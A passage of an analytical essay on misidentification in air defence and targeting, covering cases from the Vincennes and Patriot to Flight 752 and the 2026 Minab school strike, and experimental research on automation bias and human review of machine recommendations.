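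An army board recommended a reprimand for the director because, it said, he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He argues that both crews did what the army had trained them to do, and that a supervised system is fully automatic in practice when its crew is poorly trained. The army has since taught operators how to query the software for evidence for and against a classification. But Hawley thinks training is still too short and soldiers leave the job before they become good at it. A crew can therefore have the data and the time but be unable to interpret what they see.

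### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 about five minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran attributes this mainly to soldiers' failure to reset the launcher's direction reference correctly after recently moving it. As a result, every object on the operator's display appeared in the wrong direction.

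Iran's *Factual Report* of July 2020 puts the error at 107 degrees. The operator detected a target at a bearing of 250 degrees (west-southwest), on a course of 52 degrees (northeast). Subtracting 107 from both gives a true bearing of 143 degrees (southeast) and a true course of 305 degrees (northwest). The airport lay to the southeast, so an aircraft climbing away from it appeared to be coming in from the direction of Iraq.

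Nothing on the display would have looked wrong. The rotation leaves distance, height, speed and the target's path relative to the launcher unchanged, so both the true and the false picture show the aircraft flying within 18 degrees of straight at the launcher. Comparing the target's successive positions would not have helped, since all of them had rotated together. To detect the error, the operator needed to check the display against a direction he knew from another source.

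The operator had two possible ways to verify the target, and the quicker was to ask the coordination centre. According to *Operator Action #1*, a chapter of the Canadian government's report on the case, Iran says he had to contact a coordination centre to verify a target and get permission to fire. AINonline's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that he fired without that confirmation, although the air defence coordination centre had cleared the airliner's departure. By Iran's account, then, the centre had the information that would have saved the flight.

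It isn't clear that a call would have helped the operator identify Flight 752. The Canadian chapter *Command and Control Failures* notes that a civil-military coordination centre had civilian radar data and flight information for the aircraft. Iran has not explained how the launcher and its immediate commanders were connected to that centre. If the operator's contact had no access to the civilian data, the contact could have offered an opinion but no independent information about the aircraft.

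The operator had minutes at most to assess the target, but could also have tested the launcher's direction reference in the hours before any target appeared. The Government of Canada's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* accepts that a misalignment was likely, and uses a figure of 105 degrees. It argues that someone should have detected the error in the six hours after the launcher arrived and probably began operating. A crew can detect such an error by comparing the display with anything whose true direction it knows, such as a surveyed landmark or the path of scheduled departures.

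Canada's main complaint is that Iran blames the crew and leaves out the people above them. The Government of Canada's analysts say that the Iranian final report of March 2021 "falls well short" of a credible explanation and fails to set out all the relevant actions of military and civilian authorities. The Prime Minister of Canada called the Iranian account "disingenuous, misleading, and superficial" and said it deliberately ignored key factors. Iran controls the launcher and the witnesses, so outsiders can't confirm the launcher's exact angle or what the operator saw. The two governments agree fairly closely on how the display could have gone wrong, but disagree about why nobody corrected it. Canada has the better argument here, because a crew that misaligns one launcher should not be enough to bring down an airliner that other parts of the same air defence network knew about.

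### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second one but missed. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles. The downed fighter was flying from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was escorting. Both of the fighter's crew members ejected and survived.

In its investigation, published in December 2025, the US Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion within the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship. Naval officers use "forceful backup" to mean subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a superior is wrong. These findings resemble the Vincennes case more than the Tornado case. The carrier knew where its own fighters were, so the group had evidence that could have corrected the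 mistake. But backup can only help if the person speaking up has seen something the captain has not.

### Control, automation and speed

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that automation has reduced operators of air-defence systems to a minimal role. Operators remain formally in charge, but they often don't understand the software well enough, know enough about the surroundings or have enough time to question a target the system proposes. Bode and Watts worry that decades of such practice have quietly set the standard for what states accept as human control. Their argument concerns many kinds of weapons, and the *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) covers systems from close-in naval guns such as the Russian AK-630M to missile interceptors such as the American THAAD.

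The two Patriot cases strongly support them. Hawley, who spent decades working on the system, reaches much the same view from inside the US Army. He writes that officials have long considered the requirement for "positive human control" met by little more than a "warm body" at the console. Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, because its designers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's software did not have to pick out enemy missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft.

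The other cases fit less well. People, not Aegis, identified the Iranian airliner as an F-14, and the captain could have refused to fire. The operator near Tehran had, if anything, too much freedom, since he could launch without the permission he was supposed to obtain. Both men had full control over whether to fire but lacked correct information about the target. Giving an operator a larger role would not have solved that problem, and on the Vincennes, relying less on spoken reports might have helped.

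Defenders of automation reply that speed leaves no alternative, and Hawley accepts this for some threats. He says that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and fast for people to handle step by step, and that in a mass attack a crew that keeps interfering could be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

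This is a good argument for automatic fire against a salvo of ballistic missiles, but it doesn't justify automatic fire as broadly as its defenders need. The Tornado was one aircraft, and its classification would probably have changed if the crew had waited. The Defense Science Board knew that heavy attacks require automation, but still recommended more operator control over major system actions. People could also have done much of the missing work in these cases hours or weeks earlier, such as narrowing the missile criteria, loading the Mode 1 codes or testing the launcher's direction reference.

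Extra time isn't enough on its own either. The captain of the Vincennes let the aircraft come from 20 miles to about 10 before he fired. At five to six miles a minute, that gave him nearly two minutes, most of which he spent on the gunboats. The altitude information he received was correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, but after that he received false reports that it was descending.

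### Errors that were visible and errors that were not

Some of these cases involved several mistakes, and a crew that could have caught one may have been unable to catch another.

| Error | Evidence that could have exposed it | Time for the check | Could the crew have caught it at the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes: airliner reported as descending | Altitude readout on the consoles | 20 to 30 seconds | Yes |
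| Vincennes: military code attached to the airliner | Console readouts and a repeated query, both with only a civilian code | About four minutes | Yes, and one operator had the result |
| Patriot: launchers made ready in automatic mode | The batteries' current mode | Any time before the order | Yes, if the director knew to ask |
| Patriot: Tornado classified as a missile | Information about friendly flights, or a change in flight path | About one minute | Only by waiting |
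| Patriot: nonexistent ballistic missile | A sensor unaffected by the interference | Very little | Probably not |
| Flight 752: display rotated by over 100 degrees | A known direction, or civilian flight data | Six hours for the launcher, minutes for the target | Not from the target's data alone |

The Gettysburg's crew could probably have caught the error, judging by the Navy's emphasis on people who did not speak up.

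In the first three rows, the correct information was on a console or available by asking. Better displays and training can deal with such errors. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the Aegis large screens, and a setting that would make the identification unit's zone follow the selected aircraft. With that setting, the supervisor's unit would have stopped picking up signals from the airfield as soon as the airliner left the airfield.

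A better display would have done much less for the Tornado. Even with every radar return shown in perfect detail, the battery's crew would have seen a fast object descending towards them without a transponder reply. The British inquiry therefore looked beyond the battery, and the commander who reviewed it recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a test query between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off. The Tornado's crew could then have learned, before they came back within range of a Patriot, that their transponder was not replying.

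## When a target record is out of date: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The target record still listed the building as part of the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Americans had had years to identify the building, far longer than the minutes the air-defence crews had to identify a moving aircraft.

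The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not published its findings by late November. In July, Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version of the findings in April and that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which carried out the attack, had held it since. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic's reporting, noted that Washington had still not said what caused the strike. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon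 still calls the investigation ongoing, so that period might not start for a long time.

As of early July, nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment either, in which Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analysts review all the relevant imagery. A US official told CNN that the investigation replaced this stage because agencies with a role in the strike should not examine it. That reason is sound, since the DIA would have been reviewing its own label, but it doesn't explain why CENTCOM kept the findings to itself.

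Most of what the public knows about decisions inside the military therefore comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on people directly involved in the investigation. The building's history is better documented because commercial satellites photographed it.

### From naval base to school

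Evidence that doesn't depend on officials' statements shows that the school building originally belonged to the base and was later separated from it. Just Security, following an analysis of satellite images by The New York Times, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016. In those years workers put up a fence, removed the watchtowers and added three entrances for the public. They also marked out a playing area on the tarmac and gave the walls blue and pink decorations. The Los Angeles Times says the new walls and entrances were finished in 2017, and describes a 2018 image that shows a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings. The school also had a website or similar online presence for years and appeared in public map data.

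The rest of the base was still a lawful target. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. A more accurate missile would therefore still have hit the school.

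Accounts differ on how many missiles struck. The Los Angeles Times reports two, Just Security three, and an Associated Press investigation cited by Gulf News at least one. Experts who examined the fragments found them consistent with the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to use in this war. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Few other named American officials have said as much.

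Published death tolls range from 156 to 182, and nobody has produced a final count. Shalev reports that Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, counted 156 dead: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Those categories add up to 155. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The UN mission attributes at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day. It counted 22 of them at a sports centre in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

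Higher figures have weaker or less clear sources. Just Security gives a death toll of at least 165. In October, the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) published a letter from members of Congress that mentions "a reported 175 civilians", 120 of them children. Gulf News says Iranian state media reported 168 people killed, but CNN says they reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Either the state media changed their figures or one of the outlets misreported them. Apart from CNN's figure, the counts of children range from 120 to 123.

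### The label, the note and the warnings

The DIA had classified the building as part of the base. According to press accounts of a preliminary military inquiry, summarised by Just Security, CENTCOM officers created the strike coordinates from the DIA's database entry without comparing it with current images. A single entry can supply the coordinates, the line on the target list and the symbol on a commander's map. If the entry is wrong, all three will still agree because they share the same error, known as a common-cause error.

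Some American analysts noticed the changes, according to unnamed officials cited by the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper also cites a June Bloomberg report that one analyst detected changes as early as 2019 and logged notes on them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. If that is right, the American military had information for six years or more that could have led it to correct the record. An officer preparing the target list would have found the notes only by searching a second system, and had no obvious reason to do so. It isn't public whether the analyst identified a school or only noted new construction, a much vaguer clue.

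CNN's sources describe a more deliberate failure, in which senior commanders approved the strikes after bypassing database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

They may not have known that this record was wrong. The public accounts don't make clear whether a warning was attached to the school's own entry or covered Iranian targets more generally. A warning that applies to hundreds of entries is a good reason to re-examine them, but it doesn't identify one of them as a school.

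The pace of the attack made it harder to re-examine target records. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that a demand in late February for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Even rare errors matter at this scale. If one record in 500 were wrong, an attack on 1,000 sites would hit about two misidentified sites.

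But the United States and Israel chose when to start this war, while the captain of the Vincennes could not choose when the airliner took off. A first look at each site also need not take long. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare a record with a recent image, checking 1,000 sites would take about 333 hours, or about two working days for 20 analysts. Proper vetting takes longer, but this would be enough to notice a football pitch where the record lists a naval facility.

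### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, draws on more than 150 data inputs. Within the past year it has become central to American military planning. It sits between incoming intelligence and the later stages of review.

According to the Los Angeles Times' sources, planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list. The sources said staff entered the school into Maven under its old classification, along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Drawing up such lists, including assessing how well each target serves the operation's aims, used to take hours. Maven did much of the work in several minutes. Since the planners were looking for naval facilities, the false classification probably also raised the building's priority.

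The same officials said that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but added that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

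Just Security reports that, earlier in the investigation, officials had said an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the error. This fits the timeline, because the label was wrong years before Maven became a standard tool. It is also compatible with the later finding that staff relied on Maven too much, since the software could have worked as Palantir had agreed while people skipped a check they believed it was doing. Just Security suggests that such a tool may have "laundered" the old error by giving it an air of analytical confidence. Both the officials and Palantir have an interest in where the blame falls, and neither has shown the public what Maven displayed about the age of this record.

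Accounts also differ about the role of Claude, a language model from Anthropic, in Maven's work during the war. Public evidence does not establish that Claude handled the Minab record. If it summarised or ranked the entry, it would have worked from the same false label, unless somebody had also supplied the 2019 remarks or a recent image.

Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many they caught or how many false alarms they raised. Palantir built these functions within months of the strike, so somebody could probably have asked for them earlier.

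### Who could have caught the error

CENTCOM's targeting officers were probably in the best position to check the target record. They had the coordinates and access to imagery, and the United States could collect more imagery of the building. American doctrine, as Just Security describes it, requires them to use current data and review intelligence from all sources, so they may not simply accept a database's existing classification. The DIA's analysts had more time, since they could have reviewed the entry at any point in the preceding decade.

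CENTCOM also had a team for preventing civilian harm, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme behind it, which began in 2022 and called for real-time mapping of where civilians are before an attack. The administration ended the programme in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' sources said that no member of the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, but the Los Angeles Times considers it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. A team that mapped schools near the base would have had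 a good chance of finding one inside the target's outline, but only if it used sources other than the DIA's entry.

The people later in the process had much less information. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have exposed the error, and regards the failure as systemic for that reason. A crew that fires a cruise missile at coordinates from a distant ship can't see the building. NATO's final step of positively identifying the object before engagement therefore offers little protection in such an attack, unless someone else is watching the site.

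There may have been another chance to catch the error after the first missile hit. Just Security reports that the principal then moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. It is unknown whether anyone assessed the first impact before releasing the next missile. If the crews launched all the missiles on a fixed schedule, nobody could have acted on information from the first impact.

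### What a program could have flagged

A fairly simple program could have compared the target record with other data before anyone approved the strike:

- **Dates.** It could calculate how long ago someone last confirmed what the building was used for, and flag the record above a set limit.
- **Public maps.** It could test whether the aim point lies inside the outline of a building that a map labels as a school, hospital or mosque.
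- **Images.** It could compare a picture from the time of the original classification with a recent one and flag new walls, entrances or markings.
- **Other notes.** It could search connected systems for remarks about the same coordinates that are newer than the record.

The date check alone might have changed little. Records for many old military sites would exceed any reasonable age limit, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings about age and went ahead. The map check would have given a much more specific warning that the aim point was on a school, and it is harder to approve a strike for expediency with that warning on the screen. The search for notes would have missed the 2019 remarks for the same reason the officers did, unless someone had first connected the two systems.

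The map check has to test the outline of the building, because a rule based on distance would also have flagged the 12 military structures next door. It would still make mistakes, since public maps contain errors and an enemy could label a bunker as a school. It would therefore be sensible for a person to look at a recent image of any flagged target before anyone attacks it. If the program flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and each flagged target took 20 minutes to examine, this would take about 17 hours of work, which one small team could finish in a day.

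Lists of protected places can go out of date too. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement agency nearby. Just Security compares the case with Minab because planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. However, the Belgrade planners had the wrong location for a military target, whereas the Minab planners were wrong about what was at the location they meant to hit. By the American account, the databases of protected sites in 1999 still listed the embassy at its former address, so a program that compared the aim point with them would have found no conflict. A similar check at Minab could have found one, since public maps already showed the school.

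### Negligence or recklessness

Just Security and Amnesty both find it hard to reconcile the strike with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Just Security treats the failure to verify as a separate breach from attacking a civilian building. Its case is strong because almost nothing prevented verification, since the target was fixed, the United States could observe the area, and unclassified images showed the changes.

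The UN mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's reasoning that American forces acted recklessly and were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, says the mission found that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at this building, which does not mean that the people who aimed them knew it was a school.

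Just Security had doubted that the strike was a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence is not enough. The United States isn't a party to the treaty. Just Security also thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. But it reached these views when the inquiry was still preliminary and the strike looked like a mistake that nobody in the chain had noticed.

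CNN's report about bypassed warnings weakens that assumption. A general warning that records are old may be enough for recklessness even if it doesn't identify a school, because someone who approves strikes using records they know are badly out of date can foresee that some of the buildings have changed use. The imagery alone supports the finding that the United States failed to verify the target, but recklessness is harder to establish without knowing who saw which warnings.

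According to The Straits Times, the mission also reported that the Americans had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. This doesn't fit easily with the account that an old facility was put on the target list because of its label, though both could be true. A report about a commander's whereabouts would presumably have been recent, which would make it even harder to explain why nobody looked at the building.

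The US government rejects the mission's findings. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility, citing what it called the Human Rights Council's anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he conceded to Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. None of these statements addresses the charge that the United States failed to check what the building was.

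Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic than a war crimes prosecution. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. They would have to tie the failure to a particular person, which could be difficult when one analyst had seen the changes, other people maintained the database, and commanders set the pace. The charge covers only uniformed personnel, so the defence secretary could not face it. Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) reports that an attempt in November to bring an impeachment resolution against him to the House floor fell eight votes short. The resolution holds him responsible for the deaths at the school and accuses him of removing more than 90%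 of the civilian-harm staff assigned to the military's combatant commands.

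## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Some of the staff involved in the Minab strike expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which gave them less reason to look for it themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation. The officer would make one if she approved the attack on the "rocket launcher" even though a camera image beside the label showed pipes. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. For example, the software's list of protected sites might omit a clinic beside the road, and the officer might not check the paper map that shows it.

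In both examples, the operator had evidence that could have corrected the machine. If she had only the symbol on her screen, she might approve the same wrong attack, but paying closer attention would not help. Calling that automation bias would be unfair to her and would suggest the wrong remedy, because training can only improve how people use the evidence they have. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was largely in this position.

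### Following wrong advice

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and it funded research on how much software should help them choose which missile to redirect. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment with 64 engineering students, which Cummings also reported in 2004. After about 90 minutes of training and a quiz, the students received a printed table of missiles and chose which one to send to a newly discovered target. Each student did this twice, once with the table alone and once with circles showing an algorithm's ranking of the three possible missiles. For half of the students the ranking was wrong, because they had intelligence that the algorithm could not use.

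The ranking made the students faster but not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right, and chance would produce a difference that large in only about one in 40 experiments. The students had the information they needed, so following the wrong ranking was an error of commission. But the problem in which the ranking was wrong also required them to combine more information, so it may simply have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain concede that their test doesn't establish cause and effect. They still removed the ranking from their next prototype and had the software list only the missiles that could reach the target.

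They also cite a more informative comparison, published by Sarter and Schroeder in 2001, of pilots dealing with in-flight icing with and without a computer's advice. Pilots who had the advice did better than those without it when it was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. The wrong advice therefore caused errors that the pilots would probably not have made on their own.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then saw ten more of partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, which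 was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answers.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. In the statistical model, people with the least background in AI switched in response to the AI's advice 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge teaches them its limits.

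But switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants also weren't good at the task, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures when guessing would have given 2.5. Many of them apparently had the evidence on the screen but couldn't use it. For someone who is guessing, it is fairly reasonable to follow an extensively tested adviser.

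In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had even less information. They saw eight images in quick succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, which was in fact random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The first experiment had 135 participants, and the second, run online, had 423.

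When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their first answers had been right 72% and 65% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54% and 41% in the rounds where the robot disagreed. The second figure is worse than random guessing because participants were usually right at first, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, and they often switched to its answer.

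Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI, but not every reversal was necessarily irrational. If two observers make independent errors, the less accurate one should give way when they disagree. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The robot had said that it could be wrong, but nobody told them how often, and they got no feedback. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with them in about four of the 12 rounds, and the random one disagreed in about six, so the difference was hard to notice. The experiments therefore show that people readily defer when they are unsure, but not that they ignore good evidence. Participants who kept their answer had been more confident in it beforehand (66% on average) than those who gave way (49%).

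### Soldiers in training

Newer evidence from military participants is more encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where the features that identify the aircraft were visible enough to check. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so participants couldn't verify the advice.

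The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds and the public in 9.0%. These shares include rounds with correct advice, where this error was impossible. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. This difference corrects the earlier study, which argued that ordinary people could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect them to perform such a task differently.

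Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program that is more reliable than one's own judgement. The figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right had no reason to switch, but would count as having rejected the advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of advice from an AI, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The comparison covers 516, nearly all of them.

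It isn't clear why the cadets did better. They were more skilled from the start, getting 77% of practice pictures right compared with 52% for the public. They also took part three years later, after AI had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making. However, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted errors in their statistical model, so the experiment gives little direct support for that explanation.

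*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical dilemmas in military decisions, found more scepticism. Several of the participants who received advice from a robot doubted that a computer understood morality, and none mentioned following the advice blindly. However, people may not notice or admit that they have deferred to a machine. They can also examine a moral argument by thinking about it, but they cannot work out what is under a lorry's cover that way.

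None of these experiments measured errors of omission, which are closer to what happened at Minab. Experience may not protect people from these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more of them than inexperienced pilots did, though it also describes research on mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation.

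### Twenty seconds or two hours

Even a skilled reviewer needs time to look at the evidence. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person proposed as a target by Lavender, a system that searches data on suspected combatants. The Israeli army denied this account and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

The two accounts imply very different amounts of work. At 20 seconds each, one person can approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. At two hours each, the same list takes 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. Fifty reviewers would need five days to finish it, and a force that wanted 1,000 new targets every day would need 250 reviewers on duty.

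Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that reviewing each proposal for two hours catches 40 of the 50. The reviews take 2,000 hours in total, or 50 hours for each mistake caught. Even for an overstretched staff, 50 hours is a small amount of work to avoid killing the wrong person.

Whether 20 seconds is enough depends on what has to be checked. On the Vincennes, 20 seconds would have been enough to read the airliner's altitude. Deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group may require reading intercepted messages, checking how old they are and finding out who else uses his phone. If the officers' account is accurate, their approval can't have been much of a check on Lavender.

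Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. In a footnote based on later Washington Post reporting, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders made the important decision before any reviewer saw a name. With a low threshold, reviewers would have received more wrong proposals and needed more time to catch them.

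High workloads also change how people review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the kinds of mistake they thought the AI tended to make.

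A targeting staff could do the same by spending two hours on each doubtful proposal and less on the rest. But this would miss errors that the program makes with high confidence, like those the Air Force's experimental program made when its images changed, so the staff would also need to review a random sample of the confident proposals in full. If that sample included 100 of 1,000 proposals, the review would take another 200 hours.

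### What might help

The cadet experiment suggests that military training helps, but it compared two existing groups and didn't assign anyone to be trained. A better test would randomly give half of a group of operators practice in catching false alarms, then compare how many wrong recommendations each half approved. The content of the training presumably matters too, since the Patriot crews had been trained to trust the system.

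Another proposal is to make people wait. In April 2026 the advocacy group ARI called on the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds could stop someone from approving by reflex and is long enough to read a number already on the screen, but not to get a second sensor onto the target. The experiments above don't show how much a delay helps. Horowitz and Kahn found about three percentage points more switching in their harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and more hidden features.

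Operators could also commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. The aircraft and robot experiments all worked this way, and most participants still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. So committing first isn't enough, at least for people who are unsure. It might still prevent some errors, but we can't tell from these experiments, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first. It also creates a record of each disagreement, so that someone can investigate it before an attack. But the officer who sees only a symbol can't commit first, because she has nothing to base a judgement on.

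Explanations have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about a program's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A display could show the officer the image and the feature that distinguishes a launcher from a flatbed, and let her look for it, instead of telling her "outline matches launcher".

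A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of wrong recommendations, both will miss 4%, so two of 50 errors get through instead of ten. If both rely on the same label and the same file, nearly all ten may still get through. The second reviewer also shouldn't see the first one's verdict. The cadets switched about as often on advice from a human analyst as on advice from an AI, which suggests that a colleague's opinion can sway a reviewer about as much as an AI's. None of these experiments tested a second reviewer directly.

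Designers can also leave out the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless a decision aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the pilot the situation and not say what to do. Without a recommendation, operators have to form their own view, but they lose the benefit of good advice and need more time. This approach may suit a choice among three missiles better than a search through thousands of hours of drone video.

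### Compared with people working alone

Supporters of decision-support systems can reply that people also make many mistakes without them. In the Pentagon data that Bloomberg published, human analysts misidentified about one object in six. On this view, it is unfair to count the errors that people make with a machine's help and ignore those it prevents.

There is good evidence for this outside the military. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) summarises its main findings. People with AI did better than people without it by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of those without. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone,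 by 0.23 standard deviations. The loss was greater in decision-making tasks.

Both results can be true. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time. With a program's help, the same person is right 95% of the time when the program is right, but only 50% when it is wrong.

| Program alone | Person alone | Person with program |
|---|---|---|
| 60% right | 80% right | 77% right |
| 80% right | 80% right | 86% right |
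| 95% right | 80% right | 93% right |

The weakest program makes the person less accurate. The person and the middle program are more accurate together than either is alone. The best program also helps the person, but the person sometimes overrules it when it is right. Programs have improved a lot since mid-2023, so the last row may now describe more tasks. But a program can move from the last row to the first when conditions change, as Maven's algorithms apparently did when there was snow in Ukraine.

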